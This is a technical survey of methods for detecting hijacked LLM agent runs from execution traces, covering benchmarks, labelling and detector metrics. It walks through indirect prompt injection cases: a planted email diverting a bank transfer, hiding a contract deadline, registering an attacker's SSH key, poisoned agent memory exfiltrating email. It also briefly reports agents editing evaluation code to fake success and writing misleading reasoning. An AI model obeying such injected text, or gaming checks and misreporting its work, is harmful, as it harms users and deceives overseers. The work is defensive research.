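# Detecting Compromised Outcomes in LLM Agent Runs from Execution Traces

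## What it means for an agent run to be compromised

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like read a mailbox, search the web or transfer money. Strangers wrote much of the text that tools return, and they can put instructions for the agent into an email or a web page. An agent that obeys those instructions does what the stranger wants, often while also finishing the user's task. An auditor can later search the record of the agent's tool calls for runs in which this happened. Research on automating that search is new. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) found eleven works published up to September 2026 that propose or evaluate a detector for such runs, though they do not call their literature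 search systematic.

### The agent loop and the way in

A run starts with the user's request. The model reads it, usually writes some reasoning, and then either answers or makes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result, known as the observation, to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Some loops take a handful of calls and others thousands of steps, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The trace is the ordered record of one run's request, tool calls, observations and final answer.

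*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) represents each step of a trace as a thought, a tool, its arguments and an observation. The observation is the weak point, because the agent does not write the observation at step *t* but uses it to choose its action at step *t* + 1. A language model has no hard boundary between data and instructions, because it receives both as text. For example, a sentence in an email telling the reader to forward a file is data when the agent is summarising the email, but it becomes an instruction if the agent acts on it.

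An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in content the agent will read while doing its task. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection and demonstrated it against code-completion engines and Bing's GPT-4 chat.

Indirect prompt injection still works against AI agents. Much of the evidence comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* and ran with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%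 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply gave no hint of it. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Only the tool calls show what happened. Users can often open the tool-call history, but Dziemian and colleagues consider it too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively, which is a fair argument for automating the inspection.

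These percentages do not carry over to everyday use. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Real attackers would mostly lack these advantages, so the organisers treat their figures as an upper bound for a single exchange. The figures also cover only human attackers. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the same arena, and GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

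Newer models resist prompt injection better, some of them much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July 2026 figures in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model from a developer other than Anthropic stood at 16.5%. Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent found no successful attack in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI measured failures by GPT-5.6 Sol on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

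Attackers are trying this on the open web. Google's scans of public pages showed a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, though neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint saw sophisticated coordinated campaigns (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, 2026). The security firm Zscaler found a site that posed as the home of a Python library and carried hidden instructions to pay a "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested an agent on the site in a sandbox with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them (SC Media, *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). It is much less clear how often agents in ordinary use follow such instructions. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of the sessions that a security team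 audits.

### Two runs with the same three calls

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how hard it is to find such a run in the records. The example uses the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, messaging and banking work while reading content that may contain injections. Two runs make the same three calls in the same order.

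| Tool call | Legitimate run | Compromised run |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | The inbox holds a supplier's invoice | The inbox holds a planted instruction to "pay the March difference" |
| get_transactions | The payment history lists the supplier's account | The same payment history |
| send_money | The money goes to the supplier's account | The money goes to an account number found only in the email |

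A detector that reads only tool names cannot distinguish the legitimate run from the compromised one. A detector that reads only the last call can't either, because both runs end in a transfer and the account numbers alone don't show which one belongs to the attacker. The runs differ in the account number's provenance, meaning where a value in a tool call came from. In the legitimate run, the number matches a past counterparty returned by the bank lookup, while in the compromised run, no lookup returned the number.

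But provenance does not always show whether a run was compromised. Suppose the user is paying a new supplier, whose first invoice arrives by email with its account details in the text. That account is not in the payment history yet, so this legitimate payment has the same pattern as the theft. Researchers call a legitimate run that looks suspicious a hard negative, and use such runs to test detectors for false alarms.

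### Why the presence of an attack is not enough

Auditors need to distinguish three kinds of run. A benign run contains no attack. In an unsuccessful attack, the agent encounters an injection but the attacker does not achieve their goal. For example, the agent reads the line about the March difference, ignores it and pays the invoice. In a compromised run, the attacker achieves their goal, which in this example means the money goes to the attacker.

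Finding injected text in a run's observations is not enough to show that the run was compromised, because most injections fail. Kekatos and colleagues worked with 6,680 recorded AgentDojo runs in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, faced an attack. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of them, or 28.9%. A flawless detector of injected text would flag all 6,680 runs, including the 71% in which the attack failed. The share of false alarms would be higher for a more resistant model, since fewer injections succeed against it.

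An agent may need to handle text that looks like an attack as part of its job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent whose user asks it to analyse an injection. Reading and discussing the malicious text is legitimate work for that agent, whereas a travel-planning agent that follows the same text has been hijacked. The paper treats an injection as an attempt until it changes what the agent does. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule in its benchmark of agents that work through a command line. An agent counts as compromised only if injected text influences its actions or decisions, not if it merely notices, quotes or reasons about the text. By that standard, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of cases on average across 19 models.

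"Influence" is a looser test than "the attacker's goal was reached", and the two can give very different results. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a study of web agents in which simple injections diverted the agent in up to 86% of cases, but the attacker's full goal was reached in at most 16%. An agent might look up the account details that an attacker asked for but never send them. Benchmarks use different thresholds for labeling a run as compromised, which affects every detector's scores.

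Unsuccessful attacks still matter to an auditor. A web page that failed to hijack one agent may succeed against a weaker one, so the operator may want to block it. The operator can do that by changing what the agent may read, but a compromised run requires someone to find out what the agent did and repair the damage.

Injected text is only one of the things that can compromise an outcome. Others include a false "fact" planted in the agent's long-term memory months earlier (an attack described in ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*), a message from another agent that has been hijacked, and cheating by the agent itself.

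### What an audit can still do

An audit of recorded runs can identify a hijack but can't stop it. In the setting Abbasi and colleagues study, the detector scores each session once, after it has finished, and flagged sessions go to an analyst. By then, any transfer a hijacked agent made has already gone through.

One use of the result is rollback. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, argue that an operator needs to know where the attack entered and which steps it corrupted, because those facts decide what to undo and which source to distrust. How much the operator can undo depends on the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

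- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The person or agent responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A private file with a saved copy can meet all three. The transfer in the banking example fails the last two, because the attacker has received the money and the user needs the bank's help to get it back. An operator can reset a test database but can't unsend a message, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Wiping the agent's message history and starting again doesn't help either, because everything the agent has already written to its environment remains, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) observes.

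An investigation may limit damage even when nobody can reverse it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. The agent follows an injection on the release page and registers the attacker's SSH key, a credential that gives its holder access to the repository. It then makes two further calls for the attacker and finally clears its own working memory, continuing the upload in between. If someone notices only the cleared memory, an auditor can trace the run backwards from there to find the key, revoke it, and check what has happened in the repository since the key was registered.

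Audits also protect evaluation results. Most agent benchmarks report only whether the final output passed. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which the pass was misleading, including some where agents edited the evaluation code to make it report success. A developer who relies on the score alone would credit the model with an ability it never showed.

The purpose of an audit affects which errors matter most. For rare and serious incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts to focus on catching every one, because a person can easily check the few runs the detector flags. That advice holds only if the detector raises few false alarms.

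### Measuring a detector

Suppose an auditor tests a detector on 100 compromised runs and 100 clean ones, and the detector flags 90 of the compromised runs and 10 of the clean ones. Three measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of the flagged runs were compromised? | 90 / (90 + 10) = 90% |
| Recall | What share of the compromised runs did the detector flag? | 90 / 100 = 90% |
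| False-positive rate | What share of the clean runs did it flag? | 10 / 100 = 10% |

Precision and recall match here only because the two groups are the same size. Recall depends only on the compromised runs, and the false-positive rate depends only on the clean runs. Precision depends on both groups, so it falls when compromised runs are rare.

The false-positive rate can also differ between kinds of clean run. Suppose 50 of the 100 clean runs are unsuccessful attacks, the other 50 are benign, and all ten false alarms fall on the unsuccessful attacks. The overall false-positive rate is still 10%, but it is 20% on unsuccessful attacks and zero on benign runs. That pattern would suggest that the detector is reacting to the injected text rather than to what the agent did. For this reason, Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend a separate false-positive rate for each kind of clean run.

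Most detectors give each run a score and flag the run if its score is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more compromised runs but usually causes more false alarms. For a fair test, the evaluator has to choose the threshold without looking at the test runs. Abbasi and colleagues set it at the 20th percentile of the scores of compromised runs in the training data, so that the detector flags 80% of those runs. The detector may flag a higher or lower share of compromised runs in new data.

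The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen compromised run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one compromised and one clean run. The detector ranks 8,100 of them correctly, because the 90 flagged compromised runs all score above the 90 unflagged clean runs. It ranks 100 pairs incorrectly, because the 10 missed compromised runs all score below the 10 flagged clean runs. The other 1,800 pairs depend on the exact scores, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99. Two detectors with the same 90 hits and 10 false alarms can therefore have substantially different AUROCs, and a high AUROC does not determine how many false alarms a particular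 threshold will produce.

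## What an execution trace records and leaves out

A detector can use only what the trace contains. Each step has a tool name, arguments and an observation, and some logs also keep the reasoning the model wrote before the call. In the run with the planted "March difference" email, the tool name shows that the agent sent money, and the arguments show how much and to which account. The observations show where the agent could have found the account number. The reasoning gives the model's stated purpose for the transfer, which may not be the real one.

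A log can have all of these fields and still lack the detail needed to tell what the agent did. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. The benchmark's logs identify a browser click by the number of the page element and omit the text of the button or link, so a reader cannot tell "Cancel" from "Delete". Their auditing system skipped such clicks in two harmful runs and missed both runs.

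### Evidence the agent cannot edit

Zhang and colleagues take their logging scheme from an earlier system, AgentTrace, which sorts events into three "surfaces":

- The operational surface holds the methods the agent executes and their outcomes.
- The cognitive surface holds its reasoning, plans and reflections.
- The contextual surface holds the data that the agent exchanges with external resources.

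The agent's software adds each event to the log separately and in time order. The log is append-only and kept in an isolated environment, so the agent cannot read, change or delete earlier events.

This arrangement stops an agent from rewriting the log, but the agent can still write false entries. In one of the simulations, a compromised agent tries to get a second agent to destroy a data store by presenting the command as routine maintenance. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an agent may also record misleading reasoning. The cognitive surface would then contain the cover story, while the operational surface would still show the destructive command. Their threat model assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the log, so their results don't show what happens if the isolation fails.

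Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) base their evaluation framework, HarnessAudit, on evidence the agents cannot manipulate. A harness is the software around the model that executes its tool calls and, where several agents work together, passes messages between them. HarnessAudit logs every tool call, resource access, message between agents and state change during a run, and takes a snapshot of the environment before and after the run. It hides the scoring rules until the run ends so that the agents cannot adjust their behaviour to them.

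An agent's own account is weaker evidence because the model that followed the injection also writes the reasoning and the final answer. An attacker can also ask for a reply that hides the theft, as most scenarios in the public competition required. A log kept by the payment tool records the transfer regardless of what the agent writes. Snapshots can reveal that the log is incomplete if they show a change that no logged call explains.

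But independent logs do not show whether an action was legitimate. HarnessAudit can check this because its designers wrote rules for each of its 210 tasks, including an average of 55 entries per task on which role may use which tool. Its agents also use mock services, which are easy to snapshot. An operator whose agent uses a real bank would have to write the rules, and the bank might not offer snapshots.

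### Missing approvals and timestamps

Researchers test detectors on recorded runs that contain much less than this. Kekatos and colleagues counted how often three benchmarks record the information needed to check rules such as "a payment needs the user's prior approval". They examined 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 483 attack chains from STAC (in which individually harmless calls lead up to a harmful one), and 571 agent records from R-Judge, labelled safe or unsafe.

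| Information in the trace | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Identity of the recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Identity of the object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| Structured record of the system's state | None | None | None |
| Whether an action is reversible | None | None | None |

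AgentDojo runs contain no approvals because the benchmark's format doesn't allow them. Each run has exactly one user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone until it finishes. An approval is a reply to a proposed action, so it would require a second user message. The "user confirmations" in 4.6% of runs therefore cannot be replies to a proposal. None of the benchmark's 68 tools handles approvals either, so better parsing would not find any.

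STAC runs contain an average of 2.61 user messages. Kekatos and colleagues found 6 chains when they looked for approval tools. When they instead searched the user messages for words granting permission, they found 39 chains with a strict search and 70 with a loose one. But the permission came before the harmful step in only three chains, or 0.6%, because the attacks work by inserting that step without returning to the user.

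For comparison, the researchers ran the same search on 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, which tests agents on airline and retail customer service. Its instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything, and its runs average 7.08 user messages. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the user sent a message giving permission before the change. Each of those messages answered a turn in which the agent had made no tool call, as one would expect if the agent had stopped to ask. The share of runs with such a message ranged from 46.5% to 65.4% across combinations of domain and model.

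An agent trace can record approvals, but attack benchmarks lack them because of how their designers set up the interaction. τ-bench cannot make up for this, because it contains no attacks or attack labels. Its figures also give reason not to treat a missing approval as proof of wrongdoing. About 88.7% of its runs include a change, which needs prior permission, and the search found that permission in roughly 59% of those runs. In the rest, either the agent did not ask or the user agreed in words that the search did not recognise.

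The benchmarks preserve the order of calls but not the time between them, which also rules out checking time limits. Suppose a policy lets an agent export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. An export 12 hours after consent is allowed and one 48 hours after is a violation, yet both produce the same sequence of calls. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own timed logs to test such policies.

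### The twelve-field schema

They propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event.

| Fields | What an auditor could check | In the three benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|
| tool, action | Which operation the agent carried out | Yes |
| object, recipient | What it acted on, and who received the result | In some runs |
| actor, source | Who acted, and where the data came from | Not counted in the audit |
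| timestamp, session_id | When the event happened, and in which session | No |
| approval_id | Which approval, if any, covers this action | No |
| state_before, state_after | What the action changed | No |
| trust_domain | Whether the content came from a trusted system | No |

An attacker can format a line in an email to look like an address-book entry, and a rule that relies on the format will treat the attacker's account as a known contact. On AgentDojo's banking runs, a rule that checked which lookup had produced an entry gave the same results as a rule that relied on the format, until the researchers added forged entries. The two rules would therefore score the same on a benchmark without forged entries. The researchers could not evaluate rules that depend on approvals or elapsed time, because the 1,545 banking runs contained no approval calls or timestamps.

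Kekatos and colleagues argue that all twelve fields are easy to record, since the harness has the information when it makes the call. That is plausible for a timestamp or a session number, but less obvious for the state before and after an action on somebody else's server. They also concede that a field is useless if the interaction never produces a value for it, so adding approval_id to AgentDojo would create an empty column.

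### Memory that arrives without a tool call

Even a complete record of tool calls can miss the text that hijacked the agent. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can plant an instruction in those notes. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studies attacks in which an agent reads a malicious document and saves a rule from it, for example to send certain emails to an outside address. When the user makes an ordinary request in a later session, the agent applies the saved rule, but that session's trace does not contain the malicious document.

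Whether a log of tool calls shows memory retrieval depends on how memory reaches the model. Some agents retrieve memories by calling a tool such as recall_fact, so when one sends an email, the log contains recall_fact, draft_email, and send_email. In other designs, the framework searches the memory itself and inserts the result into the model's prompt. The model makes no retrieval call, so the log contains only draft_email and send_email.

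If the attacker's address in the first design exists only in the memory store and only a logged call can return it, the agent must retrieve the address before sending anything to it. Every successful theft must therefore leave a retrieval earlier in the log. Leong calls this close to true by definition and presents the measurements as the contribution. These cover eight experiments with four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 32B), lookup by exact key or by meaning, and theft by email or by document sharing. In all 289 successful attacks, across 87 distinct scenarios, a retrieval came before the theft.

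The observed violation rate of zero is less precise than it would be from 289 independent attacks, because runs of the same scenario come out nearly identical. Leong therefore calculates the uncertainty from the number of scenarios, which gives upper bounds on the violation rate of 10.4% to 35.4% across the eight experiments. None meets the 10% limit that Leong had set in advance, which would have required 35 scenarios in a single experiment, and the largest experiment had 33.

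When a framework inserts a memory silently, the trace records no memory retrieval. In a comparison using GPT-4.1, a retrieval preceded the theft in all 39 attacks that went through a logged memory tool, and in none of the 57 attacks in which a framework inserted the memory. The second result follows from the set-up, because those agents had email tools but no memory tool. It shows that attacks can succeed without a recorded retrieval, but not how often this would happen in real systems.

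In a follow-up experiment, having the malicious rule in the prompt did not stop the model from looking in memory. The prompt always contained the rule, and the only difference between conditions was whether the memory store also held a copy. The model retrieved the rule in all 108 trials when the store held it and in none of 108 when it did not, and a repeat with GPT-4.1 gave the same counts. The results disproved Leong's earlier belief that agents given the text directly were choosing not to look it up.

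A log of tool names and times can show that an agent retrieved something and later sent an email, but not that the email used what the agent retrieved. In one set of 40 successful attacks with silent insertion, 12 agents looked up harmless facts before sending the email. An auditor who saw a retrieval followed by a theft could easily blame the wrong memory entry. To link the retrieval to the email, the auditor needs the returned text and the arguments of the later call.

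### The withdrawn detector

An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended the pattern of retrieval followed by sending as a first filter for attacks, but the current version withdraws that advice. The original test used 2,520 sessions, all of them poisoned, and included no ordinary work. A rule that flagged any memory lookup before an email caught 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks. It also flagged 40 of the other 601 sessions, in which a defence had blocked the theft or the model had refused, for an AUROC of 0.956.

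Ordinary work often produces the same calls in the same order as a hijacked run. This can happen, for example, when an assistant looks up a colleague's preferences and then writes to that colleague. In an experiment with 13 models and 4,160 runs, Leong measured false-positive rates of 24.7% to 57.6% on benign sessions.

Even the lowest of those rates makes the rule impractical when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are compromised, a prevalence of 1%. The rule catches about 98 of them (97.9% recall) but also flags about 2,445 of the 9,900 clean sessions (24.7%). Precision is therefore 98 / (98 + 2,445), or about 3.85%, the best figure Leong reports at that prevalence. An analyst would have to open about 26 flagged sessions to find one real attack.

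The rule still flags many legitimate emails when it also checks the recipient. In Leong's test, a filter for outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders, and combining it with the retrieval pattern still flagged 45%. A trained classifier looked better, with an AUROC of 0.990, but its 19 features took only 22 combinations of values across the 2,520 sessions, and a table listing the usual label for each combination scored just as well. When Leong tested on combinations missing from the training data, accuracy fell to 76.2%, the same as calling every session an attack. In this dataset, the counts and order of tool calls added very little information beyond whether a retrieval came first.

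Leong also withdrew a test of the classifier on newer commercial models, because no released script or data file could reproduce its numbers.

### What OpenTelemetry records

An operator can remove the blind spot by logging the framework's own retrievals, without changing the detector. Leong writes that standard telemetry formats already define retrieval and memory operations as event types separate from tool calls. The formats come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets conventions for monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation.

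OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for requests that fetch information from a vector database or search system. If a framework emits this span, the trace would show the retrieval even if the model made no call to request it. However, the query and the list of retrieved documents are both opt-in, partly because queries may contain sensitive information. By default, an auditor might learn that a retrieval took place but not what it returned. Even when the list is recorded, it may include only the recommended minimum for each document, which is an identifier and a relevance score. The auditor would then need a copy of the memory store from the time of the retrieval to read the text.

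Conventions for recording memory operations are less settled. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's register of fields for generative AI, lists "retrieval" and "execute_tool" among its standard operations but has none for memory. Except for a few deprecated fields, every field in the register is now marked as moved to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post from the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository covers memory operations. According to Wang, the repository was still marked as in development and had no official release as of August 21. A convention affects a trace only if the agent framework implements it, so an operator should check what a particular framework emits.

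The register covers part of the twelve-field schema. It has fields for a tool call's arguments, identifier and result, and a conversation identifier that could serve as session_id. Spans supply the timing. The register has no field for a user's approval or for whether content came from a trusted system, so operators who want to record those would have to add their own fields.

### Matching calls to observations

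A script that converts raw logs into traces can introduce errors. Many logs store a tool call and its observation as separate messages and give both the same identifier so that software can match them. An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues relied on this identifier to read AgentDojo's runs. But the identifier is empty in the Gemini runs, and in some GPT runs more than one call has the same identifier, so the script matched some steps with observations from other steps.

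If all three calls in the banking example had an empty identifier, and the script kept only the latest observation for each identifier, it would attach the bank's transfer confirmation to every step. The trace would then lack the planted email and the payment history, so a detector could no longer determine where the account number came from.

The earlier script also cut every observation at 2,000 characters, which would remove any injection past that point. Abbasi and colleagues now match calls and observations by position and keep the full text. The correction changed the observations in 413 (15%) of the 2,686 compromised and benign traces in their main AgentDojo test set.

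A tool call's position in the trace is not always reliable either. Leong's harness let a model issue several tool calls in one response, and in the GPT-4.1 follow-up Leong could verify the order of the calls in only 184 of 324 sessions.

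## How benchmarks decide which runs were compromised

A detector's measured precision and recall depend on which test runs the benchmark's designers labeled as compromised. If a label is wrong, a correct flag may count as a false alarm, or a missed hijack may count as a correct pass. Designers assign labels by checking what the agent changed, having a language model read the trace, or choosing the label first and generating a run to fit it. These methods can give the same run different labels, partly because of errors and partly because designers define "compromised" differently.

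### State checks in AgentDojo

AgentDojo has four suites (workspace, travel, banking and Slack), with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases by Pinjari and Saint-Germain's count. Its simulated tools change the state of a small environment, such as a mailbox or a list of payments. After each run, one piece of code checks whether the user's goal was achieved, and another checks whether the attacker's was. In a banking task, for example, the second check could look for a payment to the attacker's account, and what the agent wrote about the payment would not affect the label.

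A run can pass both the check for the user's goal and the check for the attacker's goal. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three of the suites. The agent achieved both goals in 186 of 2,592 attacked runs.

Denial-of-service attacks don't fit this scheme well, because the attacker's goal is to stop the agent from finishing the user's task. AgentDojo labels these runs compromised whenever the user's task failed. An agent that wasn't capable of the task and never opened the poisoned email gets the same label as one that obeyed an instruction to stop. Denial-of-service runs make up 101 (4.4%) of the 2,294 compromised traces in the sample that Abbasi and colleagues use. The rule can also miss real attacks. Shahriyar and colleagues found tasks where the check for the user's goal passes even when the agent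 does nothing, so an attack that stopped the agent on one of those tasks would count as unsuccessful.

In 65 of the 392 benign runs in the sample, the user's task was one of the attacker's goals, given to the agent as an ordinary request. Such runs can show whether a model is able to carry out the attack. The benign label is correct because the agent did what its user asked, but the tool calls may look just like those of a hijacked run. A detector has to compare the calls with the user's request to distinguish the two kinds of run.

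The choice of which runs to keep also affects the test. Abbasi and colleagues drop runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removes many more benign runs and unsuccessful attacks than compromised runs.

| Kind of run | Before the filter | After the filter | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 2,364 | 2,294 | 3% |
| Unsuccessful attack | 7,247 | 4,987 | 31% |
| Benign | 628 | 392 | 38% |

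Removing short runs raises the share of attacks that succeeded from 24.6% to 31.5% without any change in how the agents behaved. It also changes how hard the benign runs are to recognise, because trace length alone separates compromised from benign runs with an AUROC of 0.675. One 2024 version of GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the compromised traces, so a detector trained on them could learn patterns specific to that model.

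An attacker's edit can also change the task. AgentDojo's Slack suite allows injected text in a channel's identifier, among other places. When Shahriyar and colleagues added text there, a saved correct solution stopped working in 40 of 132 cases because its calls still used the old identifier. An agent can therefore fail such a test without having been hijacked.

They make the same distinction for payments. A note in an invoice that tells the agent to pay someone else is an attack on the agent. But if the evaluator changes the trusted record of who should be paid, an agent that pays the new name is doing its assigned task. Under a rule that accepted any edit close enough to the original text, attackers were counted as succeeding at least once against the Mistral model on every task in their own set of 64. On 38 of those tasks, every success came from an edit that had changed the task. An auditor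 would still want to find a payment misdirected by a forged record, but the trace may not contain a planted instruction.

### Two labels for every INFUSE run

Nguyen and colleagues score each run in INFUSE with both a state check and a language-model judge. The benchmark combines 40 command-line tasks with 56 attacks, and each run has its own isolated container. It includes 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them without a defence, and 720 benign runs for reference.

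Before the container closes, code checks for evidence of the particular attack, such as a commit the attacker wanted, a changed credential or a stolen file. GPT-4o-mini then reads the user's task, the attacker's goal, and the agent's reasoning and actions, and labels the run compromised, not compromised or an outright refusal. Its instructions are to be strict and to choose "compromised" if the agent followed the injection even partially.

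The mean attack success rate of 19.6% comes from the judge's labels on the undefended runs, while the state check gives 15.4%. The two methods disagree on many individual runs, even though their averages are fairly close. The published counts below cover both defended and undefended runs, but they total 40,625, about 1,200 fewer than the full collection.

| | State check found evidence | State check found none |
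|---|---|---|
| Judge: compromised | 5,206 | 3,367 |
| Judge: not compromised | 1,022 | 31,030 |

The two methods give the same label to 89% of runs, mostly because both label most attacks as failed. They agree on only 54% of the 9,595 runs that at least one of them labels compromised. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), is 0.62 on the undefended runs.

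This limits what a detector's score can mean. A detector that reproduced the judge's labels exactly would have perfect precision and recall when scored against the judge, but a precision of 61% (5,206 / 8,573) and a recall of 84% (5,206 / 6,228) when scored against the state check.

In one run that only the judge labeled compromised, Gemini 2.5 Flash was writing a database migration when it encountered an instruction to manipulate data. Its next commands adopted that instruction's framing, but the state check found no commit made for the attacker, no changed credential and no stolen file. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements by hand and found that in most of the judge-only cases, the agent adopted the attacker's goal or started on it without producing the result. The definition used here requires the attacker's goal to be reached, so those runs are unsuccessful attacks.

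When only the state check found evidence, the agent had usually written a file or fetched a web address as part of its ordinary work, and this happened to match the pattern the check's designer wrote to detect the attack.

The size and direction of the gap between the methods also vary by model. The judge's figure for Llama 3.2 3B is 29.9% and the state check's is 16.2%, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures are 3.2% and 11.4%. Sonnet 4.6 is therefore the most resistant of the 19 models by one measure and the seventh most resistant by the other. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the low figure as robustness, since a cost limit cut many of the model's runs short. A run that ends before the agent can act on an injection is not evidence of resistance. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) recommends that evaluators report such cut-offs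 next to each automated label, along with the evidence for the label and any human corrections.

### How well the judge matches people

Three annotators read 219 INFUSE runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.85), which suggests that people can apply the definition consistently. Nguyen and colleagues compared the annotators' consensus with GPT-4o-mini alone and with the majority vote of a committee of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

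| Compared with the human consensus | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.53 | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Committee of three models | 0.92 | 93.0% | 95.2% |

The committee did about as well as a human annotator. But the labels for the full collection come from GPT-4o-mini alone, which missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied with the injection. When it judged 388 runs a second time, it gave the same label in only 90.2% of cases.

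These error rates probably overstate the problem in the full collection, because the researchers chose 100 of the 219 runs from cases on which the committee had disagreed. The judge may not even undercount overall, because on a broader sample of 2,996 runs, GPT-4o-mini called 19.5% compromised, while the committee's majority vote gave 17.6%. The 19.6% average could therefore be somewhat too high or too low. The committee's labels would be much safer than the single judge's for building a test set.

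### Keeping only the runs on which two labels agree

Zhang and colleagues leave out runs whose labels disagree. Their runs come from OpenAgentSafety, which has 356 workplace tasks in which agents use a command line, files, a browser and a chat with simulated coworkers. Each recorded run has one label from code that inspects the final state and another from a GPT-4.1 judge, which gives one of four verdicts: the agent never reached the unsafe action, behaved safely, attempted the action or completed it.

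A run counts as unsafe in the test only if the code reports an unsafe outcome and the judge reports a completed unsafe action, and as safe only if both labels are "safe". This leaves 303 runs by four models, of which 162 (53.5%) are unsafe. If each model attempted every task once, the agreement rule kept about a fifth of the original 1,424 runs.

The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test is probably easier. The rule removes every run in which the agent tried something unsafe but didn't finish. Those runs are some of the hardest to classify, and an auditor can't skip them in practice. Besides hijacked runs, the unsafe class includes runs in which the user made a malicious request and runs in which the agent did a harmless task carelessly, so scores on this set are only weak evidence about injected instructions.

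### Labels that come before the run

For AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain chose the kind of run first, reversing the usual order. They then had Llama 3.3 70B write each run in full, including the tool outputs and a label for each step. The dataset has 12,536 runs with 71,024 labelled steps, covering email, banking, web, coding and medical work. No agent used real tools, so there is no environment state to check.

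Each step has one of four labels: benign, injection point (the agent reads an injection that it later obeys), hijacked (the action serves the attacker) or failed injection (the agent reads an injection and refuses it). Each kind of run has a fixed pattern of these labels.

| Kind of run | Order of step labels | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign throughout | 4,000 |
| Hard negative | Benign throughout | 1,500 |
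| Failed attack | Benign, failed injection, benign | 1,500 |
| Full hijack | Benign, injection point, hijacked to the end | 3,136 |
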